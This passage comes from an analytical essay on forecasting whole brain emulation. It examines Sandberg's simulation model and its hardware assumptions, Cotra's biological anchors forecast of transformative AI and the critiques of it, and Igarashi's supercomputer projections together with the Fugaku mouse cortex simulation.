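This gives 3.2 × 10^7 FLOP/s per dollar in 2014, close to the value from the 2008 roadmap's commodity formula. Computing power per dollar is growing tenfold every four years at that point, but the curve later flattens towards a ceiling of 10^20, reaching 2 × 10^17 in 2067.

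Large-scale research starts in 2031. The scanning delay is −4 years, which the program changes to 4, so a scanner is ready in 2035. Neuroscience takes 27 years and is ready in 2058. The emulation arrives in 2067, after a nine-year wait for hardware.

The next table keeps everything in this run the same except the level.

| Level | FLOP/s needed | Hardware date | Arrival date | Last to arrive | Emulations per $1 million on arrival |
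|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 10^18 | 2026 | 2058 | Neuroscience | 21,000 |
| 5 | 10^22 | 2045 | 2058 | Neuroscience | 2 |
| 6 | 10^25 | 2067 | 2067 | Hardware | 0.02 |
| 7 | 10^26 | 2080 | 2080 | Hardware | 0.02 |
| 8 | 10^27 | 2103 | 2103 | Hardware | 0.02 |
| 9 | 10^30 | Never | Never | Hardware | None |

Between levels 4 and 5 the computing requirement rises 10,000-fold, but the arrival date does not move because neuroscience is the last requirement to be met in both cases. Once hardware is the last requirement, each order of magnitude adds a longer delay than the one before, because growth in computing power per dollar is slowing. The step from level 6 to level 7 takes 13 years, and the equally large step from 7 to 8 takes 23. Level 9 needs 2 × 10^22 FLOP/s per dollar, 200 times the upper limit of the price-performance curve. The 2008 roadmap's fixed delay per order of magnitude therefore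 no longer applies.

### The results

Of the runs in which emulation arrives, a quarter have it before 2053, half before 2064 and three quarters before 2080. Only 2.4% have it before 2040. Emulation can arrive early because the brain is simple to emulate, or because the project is well funded, fast or lucky with hardware. Late arrivals more often come from runs that sampled a demanding level of detail.

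Hardware is the last requirement to be met in 56% of these runs, neuroscience in 35% and scanning in 8%. Scanning rarely comes last because it starts in the same year as neuroscience and usually takes less time. Sandberg warns that these shares depend strongly on the model, and they differ considerably between his own variants.

He cares about the shares because they affect how much warning the world would get. If hardware comes last, researchers will already have emulated smaller animals, and everyone will see that a human emulation needs only a bigger computer. If neuroscience comes last, a breakthrough could follow decades without visible progress, after most people had stopped paying attention. If scanning comes last, a few scanned brains might serve as templates for many emulations. *Superintelligence Reading Group 3* notes that Bostrom also ties the amount of warning to the order of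 arrival.

Sandberg ran two variants that change only the hardware curves. The first uses data the economist William Nordhaus published in 2001, as earlier versions of the model did. The second replaces the S-curve with a plain exponential.

| Hardware curves | Runs that never arrive | 25% by | 50% by | 75% by | Hardware, scanning, neuroscience last |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| S-curve, Koh and Magee data | 20% | 2053 | 2064 | 2080 | 56%, 8%, 35% |
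| S-curve, Nordhaus data | 51% | 2047 | 2059 | 2074 | 32%, 17%, 51% |
| Exponential | None | 2101 | 2115 | 2129 | Mostly hardware |

The dates in each row leave out the runs that never arrive.

### What "if it ever arrives" does

In a fifth of the main runs, the S-curve flattens before the budget can buy the required speed, so those runs have no hardware date and no arrival date. Sandberg asks readers not to treat the 20% as a serious estimate of the chance that emulation is impossible. It is only what current guesses about neuroscience and computing imply.

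Hardware is also the only part of the model that can fail. Every run has a scanning date and a neuroscience date, so in every run researchers eventually learn to turn a scan into a working model. The chance that they never do, for instance because brain activity is not computable, would add to the 20%.

With the failed runs included, the probability of arrival is 40% by 2064 instead of 50%, and 60% by 2080 instead of 75%. It passes 50% in the early 2070s, about eight years after the headline median. If there is also a 25% chance that one of the untested assumptions is false, the probability of arrival never exceeds 60%, and the median falls after 2080. If the chance of a false assumption is above 37.5%, the probability of arrival never reaches 50%, so there is no median.

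The Nordhaus variant shows how misleading it can be to calculate the median date from only the runs that reach the required speed. In 2100, its median curve gives about a trillion times less speed per dollar than the main model's, if the two papers' units are roughly equivalent. More than half of its runs never reach the required speed, yet the median date among those that do is 2059, five years earlier than the main model's 2064.

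A low ceiling removes the runs that would otherwise have produced the latest dates. The remaining runs drew a coarse level of detail or a big budget, so their median date is earlier. Similarly, the average time of a marathon's finishers improves if the slowest runners give up.

The order reverses when every run is counted, including those in which emulation never arrives. The chance of arrival by 2059 is then about 24% with the Nordhaus data and about 31% with the newer data, the latter interpolated between the published quartiles. The Nordhaus figure never exceeds 49%, so that version of the model has no unconditional median. Its 50% chance by 2059 assumes that emulation arrives at all, and quoting it without that condition roughly doubles the probability.

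### An exponential instead of an S-curve

Sandberg acknowledges that the S-curve is pessimistic in assuming that physical limits set a minimum price for each operation. A rich enough civilisation might pay for more machines. In his second appendix he therefore fits an exponential, which eventually reaches any finite requirement. No run fails, so the conditional and unconditional medians are both 2115. That is 51 years later than the headline estimate and more than 40 years later than the S-curve median with failed runs counted.

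Growth without a limit gives a later date than growth that stops, because computing improved faster after about 2000 than over the long run. An S-curve can bend to follow the faster growth, which the program then continues for decades before the curve flattens. A straight line instead averages the recent speed-up with the slower progress before it and projects that average forward.

Each of the three variants looks reasonably precise on its own, with 27 or 28 years between the quartiles, but that spread is only about half the difference between the S-curve and exponential variants, which fit different curves to the same historical data. The spread within each variant comes from all the uncertainty about levels, budgets and research. Emulation arrives by 2080 in three quarters of the successful S-curve runs, and after 2101 in three quarters of the exponential runs. Giving these two variants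 equal weight would put the median just after 2101, if Sandberg's remark that a tail of about 10% remains for later success refers to 10% of all runs.

But equal weights would give the exponential too much weight. On the roadmap's commodity trend, which hardware prices have roughly followed up to 2026, the middle budget of $32 million buys enough speed for level 5 in 2058 and for level 6 in 2077. The S-curve median falls within that range, while the exponential median of 2115 is almost 40 years past the end of it. For 2115 to be right, price-performance would have to grow much more slowly from now on than it has since 2008. That could happen, given how much of the recent progress in chips has gone into low-precision arithmetic, but the exponential fit itself is not evidence that it will.

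Sandberg also considered curves made of several exponentials joined together. He rejected them because a modeller can get almost any future rate by placing the last joint near or beyond the end of the data. With exponentials that rise faster than his fits, or curves steeper than exponentials, hardware stops being the obstacle and the arrival date depends on scanning and neuroscience, which he found harder to estimate.

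### Hanson's objection

The economist Robin Hanson, who took part in the 2007 workshop and encouraged Sandberg to build the model, welcomed the result but objected to the permanent floor under the cost of computing. He was responding to the version with the Nordhaus data, in which costs come close to their floor by about 2040. He could believe that costs would fall more slowly, but not that they would stop falling forever while artificial computing still cost far more than biological brains, which are probably far from the best possible design. A budget that never grows also implies that the economy stops growing.

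Emulation might always cost more than a person because an emulator has to calculate what a brain's proteins do, and that could remain more expensive than having the proteins themselves, however good computers become. This doesn't quite defend the model, though, because its S-curve sets a minimum price for every operation, including those that have nothing to do with brains.

Hanson's point about money can be included by letting budgets grow. At 2% a year, they would grow tenfold every 116 years. A run that levelled off one order of magnitude short of its requirement would then reach it about a century late instead of never, and one three orders short would take three and a half centuries. So Hanson is right that "never" is the wrong label for these runs, but most of them would still reach their requirement too late to matter for anyone now alive.

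If emulation does arrive in all of the failed 20% of runs, at some point after 2080, the condition "if it ever arrives" no longer excludes any runs. The median then rises from 2064 to the early 2070s, the same as the unconditional median. An argument that emulation is more likely than the model implies therefore makes the model's best-known date later. The effect is much larger with the Nordhaus data. Emulation still arrives on the same dates in the first 49% of runs, so the median becomes the date of the earliest runs that had failed, which depends entirely on how fast costs fall after the slowdown.

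The exponential appendix addresses part of the objection by removing the floor. But it also changes the growth rate over the next fifty years, which Hanson did not object to, and this change produces the late date. A fairer test would follow the S-curve up to the slowdown and then continue at a lower but steady rate. Most successful runs would keep their dates, and the failed ones would gradually succeed later.

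### A problem with the units

Sandberg remarks that emulation is unlikely to be feasible if it needs more than 10^27 MIPS, which he describes as "roughly proteome level". The proteome is level 7, which includes protein concentrations, and Sandberg and Bostrom had put its requirement at 10^26 FLOP/s. One MIPS is a million instructions per second, so if an instruction counts as roughly one floating-point operation, 10^27 MIPS is 10^33 FLOP/s. That is ten million times the level 7 figure and falls between level 9 at 10^30 FLOP/s and level 10 at 10^43 FLOP/s.

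The remark makes sense if the unit should have been single instructions or operations per second. The requirement for level 8 would then be 10^27, ten times the requirement for the proteome, so the word "roughly" is fair.

The same error probably affects the price curves. The median curve reaches 7.7 × 10^20 MIPS per dollar in 2100. A dollar bought 2.6 × 10^9 FLOP/s on Nvidia's H200 chip in 2025, so reaching that level would take an average tenfold gain every 4.3 years, faster than any trend Epoch AI has measured. If the curve is actually in instructions per second, not millions of them, the gain is tenfold every 6.5 years, almost exactly the roadmap's commodity trend. If the labels on both the requirement and the price are wrong by the same factor, the dates are unaffected.

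A worse possibility is that the program compared requirements in FLOP/s with prices in MIPS, and so treated computers as a million times weaker than they are. On the commodity trend, this error would delay the hardware dates by 38 years. The main run's median of 2064 does not appear to be delayed that much, but the exponential run's median of 2115 is late by about that amount. Rerunning the program would show whether it made this error. Until someone does, the 2115 median is less trustworthy than the 2064 one.

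The remark about feasibility is also weak because, with a mean of 5.5 and a spread of one level, only about one run in a thousand draws a requirement above 10^27 FLOP/s. The plot of successful runs would look almost empty above that line even if hardware could meet any requirement, so the emptiness reflects the choice of inputs more than the limits of computers.

### How many emulations the hardware could run

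Sandberg also recorded the overshoot, which is the number of emulations that a million dollars' worth of hardware could run in the year of arrival. It equals 10^6 · M(T) / C, where T is the arrival date. He chose a million dollars because an emulation at about that price would start to compete with a human worker.

When hardware is the last requirement to be met, overshoot is at most 1. The project can only just afford a single emulation, so overshoot is 0.001 for a $1 billion project and 1 for a $1 million project. Large numbers of emulations would follow only as hardware prices fell, at the usual rate of a factor of ten every several years.

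When neuroscience or scanning comes last, computers may have had decades to improve beyond what an emulation needs. In the hand-worked run, a level 4 brain could have run on 2026 hardware but had to wait for neuroscience until 2058, when a million dollars could run 21,000 copies. This overshoot is far larger in some of the 100,000 runs. The densest part of the results has overshoots below 1,000, but the top quarter reaches several billion and the top tenth reaches 10^16, more than a million emulations for each person alive. A project could instead run fewer copies at very high speed, to the extent that the hardware can split a brain's work among processors.

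Sandberg says it is unclear how plausible the extreme cases are. Energy use is a good reason to discount them. Even at the physical minimum for erasing a bit, a level 4 emulation that erased one bit per operation would use 0.003 watts, far less than a brain. But a million-dollar machine running 10^16 of these emulations would need 3 × 10^13 watts, roughly ten times the world's electricity output. Even at level 3, the coarsest level with a 2008 estimate, the same number of emulations would need 30 gigawatts.

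The model separately projects energy use from Koomey's law, the historical rise in computations per joule. After 2050, many of these scenarios reach or fall below the minimum energy for erasing a bit, so computers would have to avoid erasing bits or efficiency would improve more slowly. Cooling the machine from room temperature to 3 kelvin would lower this minimum by a factor of only 100, and the refrigeration would use energy. Most first emulations in the model need considerably more power than a biological brain, and some need more than the world generated in 2010.

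Power demand doesn't affect the arrival dates, because the budget covers hardware but not electricity. This omission is minor for the middle levels if computers get close to the physical minimum for energy use, at which level 5 would take 30 watts and level 6 about 30 kilowatts. The first emulations in the hardware-limited runs would use machines well above that minimum, and Sandberg thinks energy costs could well constrain them. He also sampled the energy curves independently of the price curves, although very cheap computing would probably be energy-efficient too. Linking the two would make the power demands of the earliest emulations less extreme, since many of them arrive early because hardware improved quickly.

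## The 2020 biological anchors forecast: weights on rival hypotheses

Sandberg drew the level of detail from a bell curve, so the mean and spread he picked determined the weight on each level. The best documented forecast whose author chose such weights one at a time is about AI, not brain emulation. In *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020), Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), estimated when AI would become transformative, meaning that it changes the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Like a forecaster of emulation, she was uncertain about the computing requirement by many orders of magnitude, so she built a weighted mixture of several hypotheses about it.

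One of her main inputs came from a colleague, Joseph Carlsmith, who had studied how much computing it takes to match a brain.

### How much computing matches a brain

Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, asked what computing speed would be enough to perform any cognitive task a human brain can. He consulted more than 30 experts and tried four methods of estimating it.

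He relies most on the first method, the mechanistic one, which counts signals. The brain has 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, and he thinks the average neuron fires between 0.1 and 1 times a second, so synapses receive a total of 10^13 to 10^15 spikes per second. Allowing 1 to 100 operations for each spike received gives 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s. The same total allows between 100 and a million FLOP/s per neuron for computing whether it fires. The top of that range is enough to run a single-compartment Hodgkin-Huxley model, which he expects many computational neuroscientists to consider more detailed than necessary. He adds almost nothing for other kinds of signalling, such as glial cells (the brain's non-neuronal cells) and diffusing chemicals, because they are slower, less precise, rarer or less clearly relevant to the tasks.

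The functional method estimates the whole brain's computation by scaling up from a part that software can already imitate. An image-recognition network needs about 10^9 operations per picture, or 10^10 FLOP/s at ten pictures a second. Carlsmith guesses that the brain uses 0.01% to 0.1% of its capacity for comparable work and that the network would need 100 times more computation to be as good as a person. That implies 10^15 to 10^16 FLOP/s for the whole brain, though he calls these inputs "very made-up".

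The limit method starts from the brain's energy use, about 20 watts. If erasing each bit took the minimum energy physics allows, a computer doing ordinary arithmetic on that power could reach at most about 7 × 10^21 FLOP/s. The brain need not erase bits as such a computer does, so the bound isn't strict. The last method compares how fast brains and computers move information. Carlsmith did not check its estimates.

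| Method | FLOP/s for the whole brain |
|---|---|
| Mechanistic | 10^13 to 10^17 |
| Functional, from an early estimate for the retina | 10^12 to 10^15 |
| Functional, from neural networks that predict the retina's output | 10^16 to 10^20 |
| Functional, from the visual cortex | 10^13 to 3 × 10^17 |
| Limit | At most about 7 × 10^21 |
| Communication | 10^14 or less, or 10^16 to 3 × 10^17 |

Carlsmith concludes that 10^15 FLOP/s is more likely than not to be enough for the tasks, and gives less than a 10% chance that they require more than 10^21. He is a philosopher by training and warns that his choice of experts probably favoured low numbers. Some experts wanted a reason to add detail to simple models, while others wanted a reason to leave out any of the brain's complexity.

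### Why an emulation can need far more

Carlsmith compares his question to asking how many bricks a new bridge needs when the only existing bridge is made of steel. Studying the steel bridge can show that 100,000 bricks would be enough, but nobody has to copy its design. Likewise, a computer that reviews a scientific paper as well as a person does may use any internal method. He considers only inputs and outputs, not continuity with a particular human's identity, whereas an emulation must also reproduce the internal steps.

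The mechanistic method comes closest to emulation, but even it covers only what affects the signals between cells, at whatever accuracy the tasks need. Carlsmith treats computation that must also resemble the brain's own processing as a separate concept. He doubts that anyone can state a non-arbitrary degree of resemblance that would give a single number.

Using his median as the requirement for emulation would put the hardware date in the past. He priced a V100 graphics chip at about $10,000 for 10^14 FLOP/s, so $100,000 bought 10^15 FLOP/s in 2020. The 2008 roadmap's requirement is a thousand times higher for a spiking model and ten million times higher for a compartmental one. If computing power per dollar grows tenfold every 5.8 to 8.2 years, those factors add 17 to 25 years for the spiking model and 41 to 57 years for the compartmental one.

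His 10% is also unsuitable as a weight on the finer levels. Compartmental models need 10^22 FLOP/s by the roadmap's figures, which is above his 10^21 threshold, but that doesn't mean he gives them less than a 10% chance of being necessary for emulation. Someone can consistently believe that faithfully copying a brain takes 10^22 FLOP/s and that doing the brain's tasks takes only 10^15.

### Six hypotheses and a reserve

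Running a trained AI system takes much less computation than training it. Carlsmith cites an image classifier that uses about 10^10 operations to label one picture but took 10^19 to train. Cotra therefore estimated the total number of operations in a training run, measured in FLOP rather than FLOP per second.

She put the most weight on a family of three hypotheses in which the AI is a scaled-up neural network of the kind researchers were training in 2020. Their formula is

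training FLOP = F · H · K · P^α

F is the speed at which the finished model runs, centred on 10^16 FLOP/s, ten times Cotra's central estimate for the brain. P is the number of adjustable parameters, about 3 × 10^14, and K and α describe how the number of training examples grows with P. H is the horizon length, roughly the amount of experience in one training example, which could be a few seconds for writing grammatical sentences and years for skills whose benefits appear slowly. Cotra called H her biggest source of uncertainty.

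Under the simplifying assumption that training takes one example per parameter, a horizon of three seconds gives 10^16 × 3 × 3 × 10^14, or about 10^31 FLOP. Three hours gives 3 × 10^34, and a year gives 10^38. These are close to her medians for short, medium and long horizons, so the choice of H alone accounts for the seven orders of magnitude between them.

The other three hypotheses draw more directly on biology. The lifetime anchor is the computation a brain performs while growing up. Cotra raised this figure by several orders of magnitude because evolution had already built a lot into the newborn brain. The genome anchor assumes an AI that computes as fast as the brain but needs only as many parameters as the human genome has bytes. The evolution anchor is the total computation performed by all our ancestors' nervous systems. According to CeSIA, a French AI safety centre, Cotra assumed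 about 10^21 ancestors alive at any time, each with the computing power of a nematode worm.

| Hypothesis | Median requirement with 2020 methods (FLOP) | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime anchor | 10^28 | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | 10^31 | 20% |
| Genome anchor | 10^33 | 10% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon | 10^38 | 15% |
| Evolution anchor | 10^41 | 10% |
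| None of these: the requirement is higher | Not given | 10% |

Each hypothesis has a distribution around its median. The weights on the six hypotheses are personal judgements and add up to 90%. Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors* explains that the remaining 10% covers the possibility that every anchor is much too low. In *Draft report on AI timelines*, the 2020 post that released the work, Cotra described her estimates as "very much in flux" and asked readers not to spread the conclusions widely.

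### From requirements to years

To get dates, Cotra projected the largest training run that anyone would pay for. In her forecast, the biggest project spends $1 billion on computing in 2025, doubling every two years until 2040. Spending then grows more slowly towards a cap of 1% of the largest economy's output. The price of computation halves every 2.5 years, which means it falls tenfold every 8.3 years. Better algorithms halve the computation required every two to three and a half years, depending on the hypothesis. She limited the total algorithmic improvement by 2100 to between 100-fold and 100,000-fold.

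The medium-horizon hypothesis shows how these assumptions combine. A dollar spent on an H200 chip buys about 2.5 × 10^17 operations over three years at full speed, so $1 billion buys 2.5 × 10^26 in 2025. By 2040, spending has grown 181-fold and prices have fallen 64-fold, enough for 3 × 10^30 operations. The requirement has halved ten times, from 3 × 10^34 to 3 × 10^31, the lowest value Cotra allows, which is still ten times more than the spending can buy. If spending after that grows only with the economy, at 3% a year, and prices keep falling at the same rate, closing the gap takes another seven or eight years, until about 2048.

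Together, the hypotheses give a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors*. *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* puts the model's probability of transformative AI by 2050 at about 46% and Cotra's own overall median at 2050. Cotra explains in a 2021 AXRP podcast interview, *Forecasting Transformative AI*, that she uses the year a training run becomes affordable as a proxy for the year transformative AI arrives.

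The reserve makes the median slightly later. Without it, every probability would rise by a ninth and the median would come just before 2050. Counting the failed runs in Sandberg's model had a larger effect, about eight years.

### Yudkowsky's objection

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist who expected advanced AI much sooner, attacked the whole approach in a long 2021 essay. He argued that the number of operations in a brain, or in evolution, cannot be used to estimate how many operations engineers will need, because it describes how biology produced intelligence and engineers may find a completely different design that needs far fewer. He also argued that if current methods would succeed only in the 2050s, researchers would have three decades to find better ones.

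He also thought the answer looked suspicious. Charles Platt had observed that people always seem to predict human-level AI about thirty years ahead, and Cotra's 2020 report had arrived at 2052. Astral Codex Ten had previously counted the agreement between her date and other forecasts in her favour, but the agreement is no evidence if everyone adjusts their assumptions until the date feels reasonable. The same suspicion applies to emulation forecasts, although the dates in the 2008 roadmap leave little room for such adjustment because they come straight from a price trend.

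Holden Karnofsky, who then co-led Open Philanthropy, replied in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* (2021) that most of the criticism targets assumptions the report does not make. The report does not claim that transformative AI will arise in the way its calculations describe. Karnofsky's separate essay *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines* defends the method as a way to set limits on the date and accepts most of the specific weaknesses critics point out.

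That defence answers only part of the objection. An upper limit on the computing requirement implies that AI should arrive by some date if computing power keeps growing, but it gives little information about how much earlier a method that needs less computation might work, and Yudkowsky was mostly concerned with early arrival. The upper limit may also be too low, because the evolution anchor counts the ancestors' nervous systems but leaves out their environment. Simulating a rich enough environment might take many times more computation than simulating those nervous systems.

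### How the forecast has fared

According to Astral Codex Ten's retrospective *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, the headline date looked about twenty years too late by 2026, and predictions now range from the late 2020s to the 2040s, except among people who expect current methods to fail. Cotra had moved her median to 2040 in 2022. Tom Davidson's 2023 version of the model added a term for AI speeding up AI research, which brought its median forward from 2053 to 2043.

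The main problem was the assumed rate of algorithmic progress, not the weights. In 2025 John Crox compared the models' assumptions with data collected by Epoch AI. The forecast growth in effective computing, the amount of computation adjusted for better algorithms, was 3.6-fold a year, but the actual growth was 10.7-fold. The forecasts were close on spending and chip prices, but they had algorithms improving by 30% a year when the measured rate was a tripling. On a logarithmic scale, that difference accounts for about three quarters of the gap in effective computing growth.

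Cotra based her estimate mainly on a single study of image classifiers, which found that the computation needed to match a 2012 program called AlexNet halved every 16 months. She lengthened this halving time because she thought researchers could improve faster on a narrow benchmark than on something as broad as transformative AI. Later evidence suggested that progress is instead faster on hard tasks, where researchers have more left to improve. She had also said that she spent less time on this input than on any other.

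GPT-3, the most advanced model of 2020, took about 10^23 FLOP to train, 11.5 orders of magnitude below the medium-horizon median. Closing that gap takes 21 years at 3.6-fold growth a year, even without the slowdown Cotra expected after 2040, and 11 years at 10.7-fold. When Crox put the measured rates into Davidson's model, the model's median forecast moved to 2030.

Changing the weights has far less effect. Astral Codex Ten finds that removing every anchor except a human-like brain with a horizon of hours to days barely moves the result, because the high and low hypotheses roughly cancel. Epoch AI's *Revisiting the Horizon Length Hypothesis* concludes, on evidence it calls weak, that horizon length can't be used in practice to estimate how much computation training needs, because it is hard to measure and methods such as teaching easy tasks first can reduce that computation.

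A later Epoch AI model gives a cleaner test of how much the inputs matter. *XPT forecasts on (some) Direct Approach model inputs* reports a median of 2036 under the model's default assumptions, 2052 with assumptions from experts in a forecasting tournament, and 2065 with those from superforecasters, people with strong records of prediction. The superforecasters expected algorithms to improve by 0.09 to 0.2 orders of magnitude a year, well below the 0.48 that equals a yearly tripling.

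Cotra entered these trends as single values. Marius Hobbhahn, of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, objected that this made the model overconfident, and using distributions might have shown how much the forecast depended on algorithms. With single values, the model gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as the median forecast that Astral Codex Ten considers current.

### What an emulation forecast can borrow

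Explicit weights suit forecasts of emulation better than forecasts of AI. Readers discussing *Roodman's Thoughts on Biological Anchors* (2022), a review by the economist David Roodman, took him to object to giving probabilities to models that contradict one another. The anchors are open to that objection because they are rough guides to one unknown quantity, and it is unclear what it would mean for the genome anchor to be "true". Levels of neural detail can be given probabilities because only one of them can be the coarsest that works for emulation.

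Yudkowsky's main objection, that a different design could produce intelligence with less compute, is also much weaker for emulation, because such a design would not be an emulation. Once the level of detail is fixed, the number of neurons, compartments or molecules therefore determines the compute required. Simulation methods could still become more efficient, but they would have to reproduce the same dynamics.

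An emulation forecast also needs to reserve some probability for cases outside its list of levels of detail. The sufficient level may be finer than any listed, and emulation would come late, or no level may suffice, and it would never come. Cotra reserves 10%, but only for the possibility that the requirement exceeds all her anchors. If a forecast combined the two cases, readers couldn't tell whether the reserved probability might ever correspond to a date.

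Like Aschenbrenner's, her growth rates do not carry over to emulation, because they include AI companies' spending and algorithmic progress measured on AI systems. At 10.7-fold a year, AI developers might close a gap of twelve orders of magnitude in about 12 years. An emulation project with a fixed budget, gaining one order of magnitude every 5.8 years, would need 70 years.

The date when enough computing becomes affordable is also a worse guide to when brain emulation will arrive than to when AI will. Training uses computation and data to produce AI software that nobody could write by hand, but a large enough computer does not produce the brain scan that emulation requires.

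If developers train AI with more effective computing than a hypothesis requires and nothing transformative results, that hypothesis should get less weight. Effective computing passed the lifetime anchor's median of 10^28 around 2025, if one starts from GPT-3 and applies the measured growth. But if a computer were fast enough to run a spiking model of a human brain and no emulation followed, that would not count against spiking models, because nobody has a scanned human brain to run.

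## Igarashi's 2025 projection: dates with the level of detail fixed

A forecaster can avoid weighting levels of detail by choosing one in advance. Jun Igarashi, who simulates brains on supercomputers at the Japanese research institute RIKEN, did this in *Future projections for mammalian whole-brain simulations based on technological trends* (2025). He expects a simulation of the whole mouse brain "at the cellular level" around 2034 and of the brain of the marmoset, a small monkey, around 2044. He thinks a simulation of the human brain will probably come later than 2044. Nobody had simulated a whole human brain by 2024, which he attributes to a lack of computing power and measurement data.

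### Four trends and three dates

Igarashi extrapolates trends in supercomputers and three kinds of brain measurement. Supercomputer performance limits how many neurons and synapses a simulation can update each second, and the measurements provide data for the model. Cell type classification sorts neurons into types, partly by the genes they express, so that modellers can set parameters for each type instead of each cell. Connectomics maps which neurons connect to which. Large-scale activity recording follows many living neurons at once, and modellers use the recordings to tune and test a model.

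If a simulation needs all four, the slowest sets the date, as in Sandberg's model. But Igarashi fixes the level of detail and varies the species, so he can give a single year for the mouse, whereas the roadmap's consensus levels give dates from 2042 to 2087 for a human. Giving single years doesn't make his dates more certain, because they all depend on the chosen level of detail being good enough.

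Even the chosen level is fairly broad. The paper's keywords include spiking neural networks, which suggests the roadmap's level 4, but a compartmental model also represents individual cells and needs 10,000 times as much computing.

*The Future of Mammalian Whole-brain Simulations Estimated from Technological Trends* (Igarashi, 2021) gave earlier dates, the mouse by 2030 and non-human primates by 2040, which RIKEN's *Fugaku Showcase* (2026) still presents. The 2025 paper came out about four years after the first and put both dates four years later, so the mouse was about as far away as before. Two forecasts are too few to establish a pattern.

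RIKEN adds that once mouse and non-human primate brains have been simulated, a human simulation would take roughly ten times more computing power. If the fastest supercomputers keep growing at their pace since 2008, tenfold every 5.4 years, a human simulation would be possible around 2049. Tenfold is about right for the step from a macaque, with 6 billion neurons, to a human, with 86 billion. A marmoset has only about 0.6 billion, so the increase would be closer to 140-fold, which would take until about 2055 at the same pace.

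Neuroscientists asked about emulation gave much later dates than Igarashi. In the survey *What are memories made of?*, the median respondent gave a 10% chance of a mouse emulation by 2045, a 50% chance of one by 2065, and a 50% chance of a human emulation by 2125. Much of the difference is probably because Igarashi estimates when someone could run a model of a mouse brain, which can be assembled from averages over many mice, whereas an emulation has to reproduce one particular mouse.

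### If each neuron needed more computation

The growth rate of the largest machines is the relevant one here, because a project of this kind uses a national supercomputer. In *Large-Scale Simulation of a Layered Cortical Sheet of Spiking Network Model* (2019), Igarashi, Yamaura and Yamazaki expected the machines of the 2020s to be about 100 times as fast as the K computer, on which they had simulated 6 billion neurons. K had led the TOP500 list in 2011, so they were expecting tenfold growth about every five years. Since 2008, tenfold growth has taken 5.4 years for the leading machine and 7.3 years for the 500th.

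The table shows Igarashi's dates if each neuron takes more computation to simulate, assuming that computing is the last of the four requirements to be met.

| Computation per neuron | Mouse, tenfold every 5.4 years | Mouse, every 7.3 years | Marmoset, every 5.4 years | Marmoset, every 7.3 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As projected | 2034 | 2034 | 2044 | 2044 |
| 10 times more | 2039 | 2041 | 2049 | 2051 |
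| 1,000 times more | 2050 | 2056 | 2060 | 2066 |

If the brain data come last instead, extra detail causes less delay. If computers are ten times more powerful than needed when the data arrive, a tenfold increase in the computation required causes no delay, and a thousandfold increase delays the mouse simulation by 11 years instead of 16. There is some sign of spare capacity for the mouse. Igarashi (2024), in *Understanding the holism of the brain by whole rodent brain simulation*, reports running 100 mouse cortices simultaneously on Fugaku, RIKEN's current supercomputer. But more detail may also require more data, which would delay the measurements too.

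### The mouse cortex on Fugaku

In November 2025 a team that included Igarashi presented a much more detailed simulation of the mouse cortex, the brain's outer layer. It has about 9 million neurons and 26 billion synapses in 86 connected regions, according to the Allen Institute's *One of world's most detailed virtual brain simulations* (2025). The institute supplied the data on cell types and connections. Anton Arkhipov, who worked on the model there, told GeekWire (2025) that the model represents each neuron as a tree of hundreds of compartments.

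The simulation took up to 32 seconds of computing for each second of brain activity. Feng, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *CerebroSim*, report that the run used 145,728 of Fugaku's 158,976 nodes (92%), at an estimated working speed of 7.31 petaflops. At that speed, one simulated second takes about 2.3 × 10^17 operations, or 2.6 × 10^10 per neuron. A human brain of 86 billion such neurons would need 2.2 × 10^21 FLOP/s to run in real time. That lies between the roadmap's printed requirement for level 5, 10^22 FLOP/s, and the 10^21 FLOP/s implied by the roadmap's figure for computation per compartment. The agreement is partly luck, because the Fugaku model has far fewer compartments per neuron than the roadmap's model but uses more computation for each.

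More troubling, the simulation ran at under 2% of the benchmark speed of the nodes it occupied, based on Fugaku's 442 petaflops on the TOP500 benchmark. At the same efficiency, running the human version in real time would require a machine with a benchmark speed of about 1.2 × 10^23 FLOP/s. The roadmap's dates assume that a computer delivers its full speed. Accounting for this 55-fold loss adds 11 years to them on the commodity trend.

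Extending this model from 9 million neurons to the 70 million of the whole mouse brain and running it in real time would take about 10^20 FLOP/s of benchmark speed, 46 times that of LineShine, the current TOP500 leader. At the 5.4-year rate, the fastest supercomputer would reach that speed around 2035 and the speed needed for the human version in about 2052. The mouse date is close to Igarashi's 2034, but his date also depends on three measurement trends, so this may be a coincidence. Without the real-time requirement, Fugaku might manage a whole mouse brain today, running 250 times slower than real time. It might run somewhat faster, since many of the additional neurons are small cells in the cerebellum with few connections.

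Arkhipov thinks a macaque brain would fit on Fugaku too. By the same arithmetic, simulating one second of its activity would take about six hours.

The team describes its neurons as "perisomatic" models on the website of its simulation program, Neulite. These models usually place active ion channels around the cell body and treat the branches as passive cables. The simulation is therefore compartmental but at the less computationally demanding end of that range, and it leaves out some of the activity in the branches.

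Comparison with a spiking model of similar size shows how much computation the compartments add. Golosio, Tiddia and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Construction of Spiking Neural Networks using up to thousands of GPUs*, simulated parts of 32 vision-related areas of the macaque cortex, with 4.13 million neurons and 24.2 billion synapses. The simulation ran about 15 times slower than real time on 32 Nvidia V100 chips, each with a peak of roughly 1.4 × 10^13 FLOP/s in 32-bit arithmetic (the 10^14 in Carlsmith's price estimate is a lower-precision figure).

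| Simulation | Synapses | Machine speed used (FLOP/s) | Times slower than real time | Machine operations per synapse per simulated second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Macaque areas, spiking | 24.2 billion | 4.5 × 10^14 | 15 | 2.8 × 10^5 |
| Mouse cortex, compartmental | 26 billion | 4.1 × 10^17 | 32 | 5 × 10^8 |

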